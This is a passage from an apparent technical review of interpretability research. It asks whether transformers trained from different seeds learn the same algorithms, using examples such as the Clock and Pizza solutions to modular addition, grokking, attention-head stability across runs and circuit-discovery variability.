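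Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length. Beyond it, the models that only combined rearrangements generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The odd-or-even models could still get the parity right on sequences where they got the full order wrong. By first training a model to predict parity, Li and colleagues could also lead it to learn the odd-or-even mechanism. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the other mechanism.

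### Do simpler solutions generalise better?

The solution that used fewer attention layers did worse on longer inputs in sorting but better in minimum-finding. Coin counting tended to match sorting, though there was no clear boundary between its solutions. If simplicity means using fewer attention layers, the sorting result conflicts with a common intuition that the simplest solution that fits the training data generalises best.

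*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* conjectures that Transformers tend to handle longer inputs when a short program written in Transformer operations solves the task at every length. Sorting has such a program, but a model can still learn a different solution that works only at the training length. So even when a simple general solution exists, a particular run may not find it.

The intuition has less theoretical support than its popularity suggests. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of the whole class of models that a learning method can choose from. No comparable theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to how well it generalises. The classical theorems also assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they wouldn't cover longer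 lists.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between keeping a model's description short and predicting the data well. In its image experiments, a preference for simplicity could lead a network to rely on a misleading colour, or keep it from memorising complicated watermarks. The effect on generalisation depended on which features were simple and which were reliable.

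Their theory doesn't easily explain the sorting models. Both solutions predict the training data almost perfectly, so an ideal learner of this kind should always choose the one with the shorter description. But the runs produced both, and a slight adjustment to the initial weights changed the proportions.

The single-stage solution may not be the simpler one. It uses fewer attention layers, but if Gatmiry and colleagues are right about embedding size, a narrow model needs larger weights to sort with one attention layer than with two. The two-stage solution could then be simpler if we measure simplicity by the size of the weights.

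## When are different-looking solutions the same algorithm?

Longer lists revealed the difference between the two kinds of sorting model, but modular addition has no equivalent test. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and give the remainder after dividing by p, so with p = 13, 8 + 9 gives 4. There are only p² possible inputs, so two models that get all of them right compute the same function. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how closely one compares them, and researchers have disagreed about that since 2023.

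### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At k = 1, the numbers go round the circle once, in order. At k = 2, each step covers twice the angle, so they go round twice.

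The *Clock*, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. To find the point at angle w(a + b), it has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

and similarly for the sine. Each candidate answer c has its own point on the circle, and its score depends on how close that point is to the computed one:

Clock score = cos w(a + b − c).

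The *Pizza* avoids this multiplication by averaging the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, on the line through the centre at half the angle w(a + b). A later step doubles the angle, which gives

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The feed-forward block does the doubling. Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and that ReLU units can easily produce absolute values. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the 512 hidden units of a trained Pizza model do it. Each unit measures the midpoint's position along one direction, at angle φ, and writes to the output at almost exactly twice that angle. With θ for half of w(a + b), the sum over units approximates an integral:

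∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2θ − wc), for φ from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the Clock score times a constant, and the midpoint's distance from the centre multiplies the whole expression. Yip and colleagues confirmed this account in another 150 Transformers.

The Pizza algorithm works poorly when that distance is small. If a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and every score is close to zero. For 8 + 2 modulo 13, the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| is 0.12 at frequency 1 but 0.97 at frequency 2.

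| Frequencies | Score of 10 | Closest wrong answers | Their score | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 | 9 and 11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 3 and 4 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.09 | 3 and 4 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

Two frequencies together do better than either alone, partly because the wrong answers that score close to the correct one are different at each frequency. The Clock also gains from using several frequencies, although at any one frequency its correct answer leads by the same amount, 0.11, for every input pair.

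When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained Pizza model's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and the errors were concentrated at the algorithm's weak spot, particular values of a − b. With three circles, the Pizza model reached 91.4 per cent accuracy and a Clock model reached 100 per cent. The Pizza model also had three extra circles at double the main frequencies, which Zhong and colleagues thought contributed little to the final predictions. In the Pizza model that Yip and colleagues studied, however, doubled frequencies compensated for the weak spot, making the model's overall scores look more like a Clock's.

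### How width and attention shift models between them

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify runs automatically. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A Pizza's score depends on a − b, so its distance irrelevance should be low. It was 0.17 for their typical Pizza and 0.85 for their typical Clock. *Gradient symmetricity* is the cosine similarity between the effects of small changes to the first number's embedding and to the second's. It was 0.99 for the Pizza and 0.33 for the Clock.

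Fitting the formulas to a model's scores is less decisive. For single circles of the Pizza model, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance, but the Clock formula also explained 75 per cent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each algorithm's formulas explain 81 per cent of the variance in artificial scores generated from the other's formulas. For an ideal Pizza with evenly spread differences, the figure is exactly 8/π², so one should expect the wrong algorithm's formulas to explain about 80 per cent of the variance.

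Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention by replacing each attention pattern M with αM + (1 − α)J, where all entries of J are equal. At α = 1 the model has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 it attends to every token equally. They trained one-layer models with random values of α and widths from 32 to 512. The models learned Clocks when attention was strong and Pizzas when it was weak. Wider models needed stronger attention to learn Clocks, so increasing the width at a fixed α could change the learned algorithm from Clock to Pizza.

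Their explanation is that attention can supply the multiplication a Clock needs, because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. A wider model has more capable linear layers, while each attention weight is still a single number. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

The map includes only models with perfect accuracy and circular embeddings. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer Transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for models with two to four layers. The other models arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these models unexplained. The change from Pizza to Clock was also gradual, which suggests that some models are hybrids that use Pizza for some circles and Clock for others.

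### Different seeds choose different frequencies

With p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, because k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle. The Pizza model above used 3, 15 and 17. Another run could use any three of the 29, which allows 3,654 combinations.

For a prime p, no single frequency is better than any other. Multiplying every number by the same constant m preserves addition, because a + b = c implies ma + mb = mc. With p = 13 and m = 5, this renaming turns frequency 1 into 5 and frequency 2 into 10, which is equivalent to 3 because 13 − 10 = 3. A model with frequencies 3 and 5 is therefore a model with frequencies 1 and 2 with its numbers renamed. Renaming sorts the 3,654 combinations for p = 59 into 126 groups of 29. Combinations from different groups aren't quite equivalent, since they can favor the right answer by different margins, but they use the same steps,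 so it seems natural to count them as one algorithm with different constants.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime p, the hidden units of a simple ReLU network can be assigned any non-zero frequencies. If their phases are random, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The task itself doesn't favour one set of frequencies, so the initial weights and early training determine which ones the network learns.

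A less obvious renaming can make one algorithm look like another. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) trained a one-layer Transformer on multiplication modulo 113. Earlier researchers had reported that such models use all frequencies, unlike models trained on addition. But writing each number as a power of a fixed base turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1.

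When Nguyen reordered the numbers by their exponents, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 hidden units responded almost entirely to one frequency each, compared with none in the ordinary order. The evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations rather than ablations, but such a clean pattern seems unlikely to be accidental. Nguyen found the mechanism in about 80 per cent of seeds, with different frequencies each time. The paper still calls it universal, and doesn't describe what the other seeds learned.

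### The Chinese-remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions of simpler networks are all versions of one algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a sum by working with smaller moduli. For example, to add 8 and 11 modulo 15, one can work modulo 3, where the answer is 1, and modulo 5, where it is 4. The only number from 0 to 14 with both remainders is 4, so the answer modulo 15 is 4.

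A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. McCracken and colleagues replace exact remainder classes with *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle for some frequency. For p = 13, the numbers nearest to 0 at frequency 1 are 11, 12, 0, 1 and 2. At frequency 5 they are 10, 5, 0, 8 and 3. Each set contains five of the thirteen numbers, but only 0 is in both. A network can therefore identify the answer precisely by combining several approximate cosets, each of which only narrows it down.

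They prove two main results, both of which assume that each hidden unit responds to a sine wave in a plus a sine wave in b. One is that such units are active on approximate cosets. The other concerns how many frequencies a network needs. If m frequencies are chosen at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

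For p = 59 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. A modulus ten times as large needs only about two more. Likewise, the number of frequencies that trained networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But the proof uses scores that have the Clock form, so it doesn't cover the Pizza's weak spot.

The rest of the case is empirical. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers over a wide range of settings, and could usually replace the hidden units with fitted waves without losing accuracy. First-layer units were nearly always simple sums of waves, while fitting the later layers of Transformers also required waves in a + b. No one has proved that training must lead to such units. One-layer networks without a trained embedding learn all the available frequencies rather than a handful, and McCracken and colleagues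 say they don't know why.

A single hidden unit also indicates the answer only roughly. With p = 13, a unit that computes cos(2πa/13) + cos(2πb/13) is active for 0 + 0 but not for 6 + 7, although both sums are 0 mod 13. The intersection of sets therefore describes many units together better than it describes any single unit.

McCracken and colleagues call their account a template that different circuits can implement, much as one search procedure can use different data structures. They accept that a Clock and a Pizza could implement it differently, so their account doesn't contradict the formulas of Zhong and colleagues, which describe details the template leaves out. The risk is that the template would fit almost any network that combines a few frequencies.

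### Do the Clock and the Pizza share a geometry?

Many of the same researchers went further in a second paper. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks don't learn the Clock at all in practice. They look at the input to each first-layer hidden unit, which they take to have the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ set which values of a and b the unit responds to most. They then prove what shape the inputs to all the units of one frequency must form.

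If φ = ψ in every unit, all these inputs are weighted sums of two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the pairs (a, b) fill a disc. If the phases vary independently, the inputs are weighted sums of four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a projection of the torus. The Clock's circle, with coordinates cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), can't occur in either case.

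This last part follows almost directly from the assumption, because the Clock needs products and a unit that adds a function of a to a function of b contains none. The argument therefore depends on whether trained networks have such units.

The evidence on that point is fairly strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two were Transformers, one with constant attention, which supposedly learns the Pizza, and one with trained attention, which supposedly learns the Clock. In both, most units had nearly equal phases. In a simple network that received a and b side by side, the phases varied widely. The researchers also examined one frequency in each of the Clock and Pizza models published by Zhong and colleagues. In both models, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance, as they should for a disc.

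Phases also explain how one kind of unit can produce both sets of scores. Suppose a network has many units with evenly spread phases, and each writes cos(wc + φ + ψ) to the score of answer c. Averaging over the units gives

- 0.21 |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c) if φ = ψ in every unit
- 0.14 cos w(a + b − c) if φ and ψ are independent.

The first is the Pizza score and the second is the Clock score, each multiplied by a constant. When the phases are independent, different units have their weak spots at different values of a − b, so the weak spots average out. A network can therefore produce a Clock's outputs even if none of its hidden units receives a product, and distance irrelevance is a poor test of whether a network follows the Clock's internal steps. Every network in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on this test, well inside the Clock's range, but these scores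 don't establish how the networks computed their answers.

The two Transformer designs, one with constant attention and one with trained attention, still differ somewhat. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the distance between the designs' phase distributions, where 0 means identical. It was 0.03, small but statistically significant, compared with 0.29 between two simpler networks, one that added its inputs and one that kept them side by side. For gradient symmetricity, the distance between the Transformer designs was 0.77, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the designs are very close under all metrics.

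A few units in the trained-attention models also responded to a wave in a + b, so attention seems to do a little multiplication. The theorem strictly separates equal phases from unequal ones, but the phases in these models were mostly close without being equal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in each shape, using 100 seeds per model, and the two designs gave nearly identical counts. But such counts ignore distances, and the method tends to miss small holes.

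On balance, the evidence favors a single family of solutions, in which the phases can be more or less closely tied, over two separate algorithms. How closely the phases are tied still affects the computation, because tied phases create a weak spot that other frequencies must compensate for.

### How to extract an algorithmic core

Researchers found the Clock and the Pizza by guessing an algorithm and then looking for it. Schiffman first looks for a small subspace that matters to the task, then asks what it computes. The method searches for directions in a layer that are both active (they vary across inputs) and relevant (changing them affects the output).

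Let H be the matrix of a layer's activations, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. Let J be a matrix of derivatives, which records how much each output would change with a small change in each activation. The method computes the singular value decomposition

HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ,

and keeps the first r columns of U, which have the largest singular values. The core is the subspace spanned by the columns of HᵀU_r. If one coordinate varied a lot but the output ignored it, and another could affect the output but never varied, neither would contribute. An ordinary principal component analysis would pick up the first of these. Schiffman then tests by ablation whether the core is necessary and sufficient.

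The simplest test used a Markov chain with four states. At each step the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next one, so the best strategy is to predict that it will stay. Schiffman trained three one-layer Transformers with an embedding size of 64 and found a three-dimensional core in each. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8 per cent, and removing it reduced accuracy to 24–26 per cent, about chance.

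These are the cores mentioned earlier, which are nearly perpendicular between runs but have a CCA near 0.99. That figure, strictly closer to 0.98, is the average of three canonical correlations. For each pair of runs, the first two were 0.999 and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96. The first two are less informative than they look, because in a follow-up with 12 seeds, even random three-dimensional subspaces from different runs had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65. The third correlation distinguishes the cores from chance most clearly, at 0.95 for the cores and only 0.16 for the random subspaces.

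Schiffman also fitted a linear map from each core vector to the next one in the sequence. A map's eigenvalues describe how it stretches and rotates its space, and they don't depend on the choice of axes, so they can be compared between runs. Apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that every such chain has, the chain's eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5. The fitted maps had eigenvalues of 0.75 ± 0.25i and between 0.48 and 0.51.

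This match is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems. Suppose a subspace only recorded the current state, as one of four points in three dimensions. The next vector would then record the next state, and because the states follow the chain, the fitted map would have the chain's eigenvalues even if the model had computed no prediction. The match does show that the cores record the state cleanly. Among the subspaces Schiffman compared, only the cores and the leading principal components passed both ablations and recovered the eigenvalues.

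### Grokking and the growth of cores

For a harder test, Schiffman trained three two-layer Transformers on addition modulo 53, using half of the 2,809 pairs as training data. The models memorised the training pairs, but accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about epoch 800, when it jumped to 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The delay was much longer in Nguyen's multiplication model, which had memorised its data by about epoch 500 but generalised only between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

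Weight decay is the usual explanation. Once a model has memorised its data, the loss hardly changes the weights any more, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. Memorising requires large, unstructured weights, so weight decay gradually favours the periodic solution.

The cores appeared at the same time as the jump. Before the jump, no small subspace was both necessary and sufficient. After it, a linear map could turn the average core vector for each answer into the average for the next answer. The map's eigenvalues lay on the unit circle, as they do for rotations. All three runs had such rotations, but at different frequencies.

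Schiffman then continued training to epoch 20,000. With weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to about 50 dimensions. They stayed small in copies of the models that had weight decay switched off at epoch 900. The extra dimensions were mostly redundant. At epoch 2,000, the first 10 directions were enough for full accuracy, but 18 had to be removed before accuracy fell to chance. The number needed for full accuracy stayed about the same while the number that had to be removed kept rising.

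A penalty on large weights leads to a larger core because it applies to the sum of squares, which is smaller when many components contribute. Suppose each frequency has an amplitude that multiplies its Clock score, and the right answer must score at least 1 higher than every wrong one. For p = 13, the penalty falls steeply as more frequencies are used.

| Frequencies, with equal amplitudes | Smallest lead at amplitude 1 | Sum of squared amplitudes for a lead of 1 |
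| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11 | 76 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 6.7 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 2.35 | 0.54 |
| All six | 6.5 | 0.14 |

Schiffman's version of the argument requires the correct answer to have a lead over only one wrong answer, the next number up. It also uses all the frequencies, but with very uneven amplitudes. For p = 53, the highest frequency would get about 285 times the amplitude of the lowest. Counting every wrong answer removes this imbalance, as it should, since no frequency is special when p is prime.

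Both versions assume that the penalty for a frequency is the square of its amplitude. In a real network the amplitude is a product of weights in several layers, so the penalty probably rises more slowly. If it were proportional to the amplitude, Schiffman's version would put everything on one frequency, while the version in the table would still favour all six.

Schiffman found that the fitted maps had close to the maximum of 26 frequencies by the end of training, but this count adds little to the evidence from ablation. Once a core has 52 dimensions, even 53 randomly placed average vectors would almost certainly allow a linear map that carries each to the next, and that map would have all 26 frequencies. Elsewhere, Schiffman guards against such accidental fits by testing the maps on steps left out of the fitting, but the frequency counts come from fits that used every step. The frequencies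 in the embedding matrix late in training would be a better check.

The same theory predicts how long grokking takes. If every available frequency contributes to the lead, a larger modulus p and stronger weight decay should both shorten the delay. Schiffman tested both with 12 seeds per setting. The delay was almost exactly inversely proportional to the weight decay, and it fell as p rose from 31 to 101. Models with p = 11, 13 or 17 hadn't grokked after 50,000 steps.

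A larger modulus also means more training pairs, which could itself explain the shorter delay. To check, Schiffman kept p at 31 and enlarged the training set, either with separate copies of the task or with alternative names for the numbers. The delays stayed within about a third of the prediction for p = 31, while predictions based on the amount of data were off by a factor of two to four.

### Shared information and shared steps

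Schiffman compared cores across only three seeds per toy task, except in the 12-seed follow-up on the Markov chain. Three runs could easily miss a less common type of solution, such as the one that 26 per cent of runs learned in one of the sorting experiments.

More seeds wouldn't fully answer the question, because a core describes what a layer contains, not how the model computed it. A Clock and a Pizza both produce vectors that encode cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), so cores taken near the output could match even if one model had multiplied and the other had averaged and doubled. Two sorting models could also share a core for the next number even if only one of them needed its second attention layer to compute it.

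Comparing a step of the computation is a stricter test. Schiffman did this with six pretrained language models, the smallest of which was GPT-2 Small. The models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A core at the last word was sufficient but not necessary, so Schiffman extracted another at the repeated name and fitted a linear map from it to the core at the last word. When Schiffman altered the core at the repeated name, a model's own map predicted, on average, 77 per cent of the resulting change in the core at the last word. A map transferred from another model predicted 60 per cent.

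These were different models rather than different seeds of one design, so the result is little evidence of how much the seed matters. The same method could compare many seeds on modular addition, extracting one core just after attention and another after the feed-forward block. The core after attention would show whether attention had already multiplied the two numbers' coordinates, as in the Clock algorithm, or only averaged them, as in the Pizza algorithm.

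## Do attention heads recur from one seed to the next?

Schiffman compared cores taken from whole layers. Researchers who compare individual attention heads find the same familiar types in nearly every run, but the number of heads that perform the same function and their positions in the model vary. In the largest comparison, Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models of 26 designs and found that heads in the middle layers recur least. They did not measure how high unrelated heads would score, so it is unclear how much this result means.

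### A stability score for heads

Bali and colleagues trained 26 designs. The first 24 covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, feed-forward blocks or none, and the Adam or AdamW optimiser. They ran each of these 50 times on about 2 billion tokens. The other two designs were 12-layer models of the GPT-2 Small type, one per optimiser, with five runs each on 9 billion tokens. The embedding size was 512 in the first 24 designs and 768 in the last two, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of width.

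Bali and colleagues compute a stability score for a head in one chosen run, called the anchor. In each other run, they find the head in the same layer that is most similar to the anchor head, averaged over the prompts. The score is the mean of these similarities across the other runs.

Suppose the anchor head always attends to the previous token. On a three-token prompt, its rows of attention weights are (1), (1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A head in run B with rows (1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.98 to the anchor head. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a similarity of 0.78. The table continues this made-up example with a second prompt and a third run.

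| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run B, head 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Run B, head 2 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Run C, head 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Run C, head 2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The best matches are 0.96 in run B and 0.80 in run C, so the anchor head's stability is 0.88.

### The dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, and slightly larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16.

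Bali and colleagues also compared each head with heads in every layer. This raised the best-match scores slightly, as expected with more candidates, but most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer. Heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

The stability curve for each design describes a single anchor model, which limits what the large number of runs can show. Fifty runs give 49 comparisons with that one model, and the curve for another anchor might dip in a different place. The 12-layer models also differ from the rest in width and training data, so the evidence on depth comes mainly from the designs with 2, 4 and 8 layers.

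### How high would unrelated heads score?

Choosing the best match could inflate the similarities a lot. If the similarities between unrelated heads were normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of eight would average 0.71, about as high as the real heads in layer 5. The best of sixteen would average 0.77, which might be why the gap between layers was smaller in the 16-head designs.

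The dip could partly reflect differences in this chance level between layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. In a layer where all the heads behave alike, any head has a good match in any other run, even if no individual head recurs. Comparing a head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads in its own layer could check for this.

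Heads that attend mainly to the first token, regardless of the text, are probably easy to match across seeds. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, classified 20 per cent of the heads in a 124-million-parameter model this way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a share of 43 to 78 per cent in models of about a billion parameters.

Several heads can also share one best match. If the anchor had four previous-token heads and another run had only one, all four would score close to 1. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) instead pairs heads one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm, which minimises the total distance between partners. Three of the four heads would then have to take worse partners, and the score would reflect the difference in number.

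The chance level also makes the effect of prompt length harder to interpret. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But two unchanged heads can also score lower on longer prompts, so the raw scores don't establish whether the runs agree less.

### Query weights and AdamW

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation across layers was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, with a median of −0.68 among the 8-layer designs. (In 2-layer designs the correlation is 1 or −1, because two points always lie on a line.) Only two of the eight correlations for 8-layer designs are individually significant. Both quantities also change with depth, which could produce the correlation even if neither affects the other. The size of the query weights also isn't determined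 by what a head does, since doubling them and halving the key weights leaves attention unchanged.

This correlation led Bali and colleagues to try AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam. AdamW clearly raised stability in all the attention-only designs. In designs with feed-forward blocks, the gains were clear at 8 and 12 layers but small in shallower models. Perplexity hardly changed, so the optimiser can affect how similar the heads look with little effect on how well the model predicts text.

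The comparison between Adam and AdamW is cleanest in models with up to 8 layers, where both used a learning rate of 0.0001. In the 12-layer models, AdamW used that rate but Adam used half of it, so the learning rate could account for some of the difference between the optimisers.

Weight decay could make runs agree more by erasing traces of their initial weights. The published settings for the smaller models imply about 390,000 steps if each batch held five sequences of 1,024 tokens. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 0.99999 before applying the update from the data. A weight that the data never affected would end at about 2 per cent of its starting value with AdamW, but would stay unchanged with plain Adam.

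A less interesting explanation is that weight decay makes attention flatter. It shrinks the query and key weights, which limits how sharply a head can attend, and two heads that both spread their attention evenly have a similarity of 1 even if they differ in other ways. The same effect could produce the correlation with query weights. One could separate the two explanations by comparing AdamW and Adam runs after subtracting a chance level calculated for each.

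### What a head writes

Attention patterns don't show what a head copies, but two other papers match heads in ways that account for it. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) correlates the heads' outputs before the final output matrix, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* compares the weight products that determine where a head attends and what it copies. Applying either method to the runs of Bali and colleagues would show whether heads with similar patterns also have similar effects.

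The residual stream seemed more stable than the heads that write to it, and Bali and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why different runs give similar outputs. But they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so a higher score for the stream doesn't by itself mean closer agreement. With one vector for each of their 100 prompts, random vectors of length 512 would score about 0.84 on linear CKA, though the figure may differ for the non-linear version they used. Computing CKA on the heads' outputs as well, with the same inputs and a shuffled baseline, would allow a fair comparison.

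They also ablated each head of the anchor, measured the rise in perplexity, and correlated that rise with head stability within each layer. The correlations became more negative in later layers, which they take as a sign that unstable heads matter more there. They acknowledge that the correlations are small and noisy. With eight heads per layer, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the claim that the least stable heads are among the most important needs better evidence.

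### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Searching for a known type of head avoids some of these problems because the definition is the same in every run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond: in function, in position, in when they develop, in how they connect to other components, and in where they lie in the space of possible weights. Two runs may agree in some of these ways and differ in others.

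Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They appeared in every run around step 1,000, but in different places. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, the strongest one was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured only attention, not what these heads contribute to predictions.

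*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that induction heads also form at similar times across three seeds. The heads' positions can vary a lot, as Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) show in *What Survives the Reset*. They trained a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters three times, starting its attention and feed-forward layers from the same random weights each time. The seeds changed the initial embeddings, the data order and how the software divided text into tokens.

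The three runs developed 12 induction heads in total, and no two runs had one in the same position. If each run had four induction heads placed at random among its 144 heads, two runs would share only 0.11 positions on average, so the lack of overlap is what we would expect by chance. The layers' starting weights apparently did little to determine which heads became induction heads.

When Fittschen and colleagues instead started from layers already trained on other English text, with new embeddings and a new output matrix, induction heads appeared in nearly the same places in every run. The heads common to all three runs were exactly those the earlier training had produced.

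They also built an induction circuit by hand and placed it in an otherwise random model. After training on 30 million words, this model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the model with the full set of trained layers and 88.4 for an ordinary random start. They copied no trained weights into the circuit, although they designed it using statistics measured on the trained model. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the heads compute rather than from their particular weights.

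### One task, different numbers of heads

Runs can also divide the same job among different numbers of heads. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same task as Schiffman. In that task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave a drink to someone, and the right answer is "Mary". If the sentence repeats "Mary" instead of "John", the right answer is "John".

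He and colleagues ran the model on both versions of each sentence, then replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word of one version with the same heads' outputs from the other. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this switched the model's answer on more than 90 per cent of sentence pairs. All ten runs were 91 to 99 per cent accurate, but the smallest sufficient set had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair of heads was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set their search found had five.

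The counts depend on the cutoff, since a head that switches 91 per cent of answers is classed as sufficient and one that switches 89 per cent isn't. But the cutoff can't explain the most extreme difference between runs, where the best single head switched 99.4 per cent of answers in one and 23.6 per cent in another. Both runs could still use the same mechanism, if one copies the name with a single strong head and the other with several weaker ones.

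The division of work among heads also kept changing within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of answers that the best single head could switch fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. Differences between two seeds at one checkpoint may therefore also appear within either run over time. But seeds don't always differ on this measure. In each of five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient.

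Xu found a larger difference between seeds in where the important heads were located. Xu trained an 8-layer model with 51 million parameters from six seeds on children's stories, some of which had a secret code inserted near the start and a question about it later. In one run, ablating four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while ablating four other heads in that layer had no effect. At a later checkpoint, the model from this run was still 94 per cent accurate with all 32 heads in the last two layers removed. In the other five runs, Xu's method selected heads in the last three layers.

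In one of those five runs, ablating the selected heads cut accuracy from 53 to 27 per cent. Ablating the four first-layer heads with the same numbers as in the first run cut it to 25 per cent, and Xu concludes that both runs use these heads. This doesn't follow, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and Xu reports no control that removed other first-layer heads from this run. Xu also contradicts this result in a figure caption, which states that removing another seed's heads has no effect.

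### Two circuits from the same model

Some apparent differences between seeds may come from the method used to find a circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that repeated searches of a single model can return different circuits. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and must predict D.

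Makou and colleagues searched for circuits with a method called ACDC, which starts with all the connections between components and removes those that make little difference to the output. They ran it on common words, rare words, two groups in between and a mixture, with three fresh sets of examples for each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either.

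Repeating the search on new examples from the same group of words produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.59 in the 160-million-parameter model and 0.39 in the largest. Circuits from different groups overlapped only slightly less, by 0.01 to 0.03. A researcher who ran one search for rare words and another for common words could easily mistake this variation between searches for evidence that the model handles them by different mechanisms.

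Further tests suggested otherwise. Connections found for only one group helped with the other groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as they helped with that one. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small Transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the method detected the difference.

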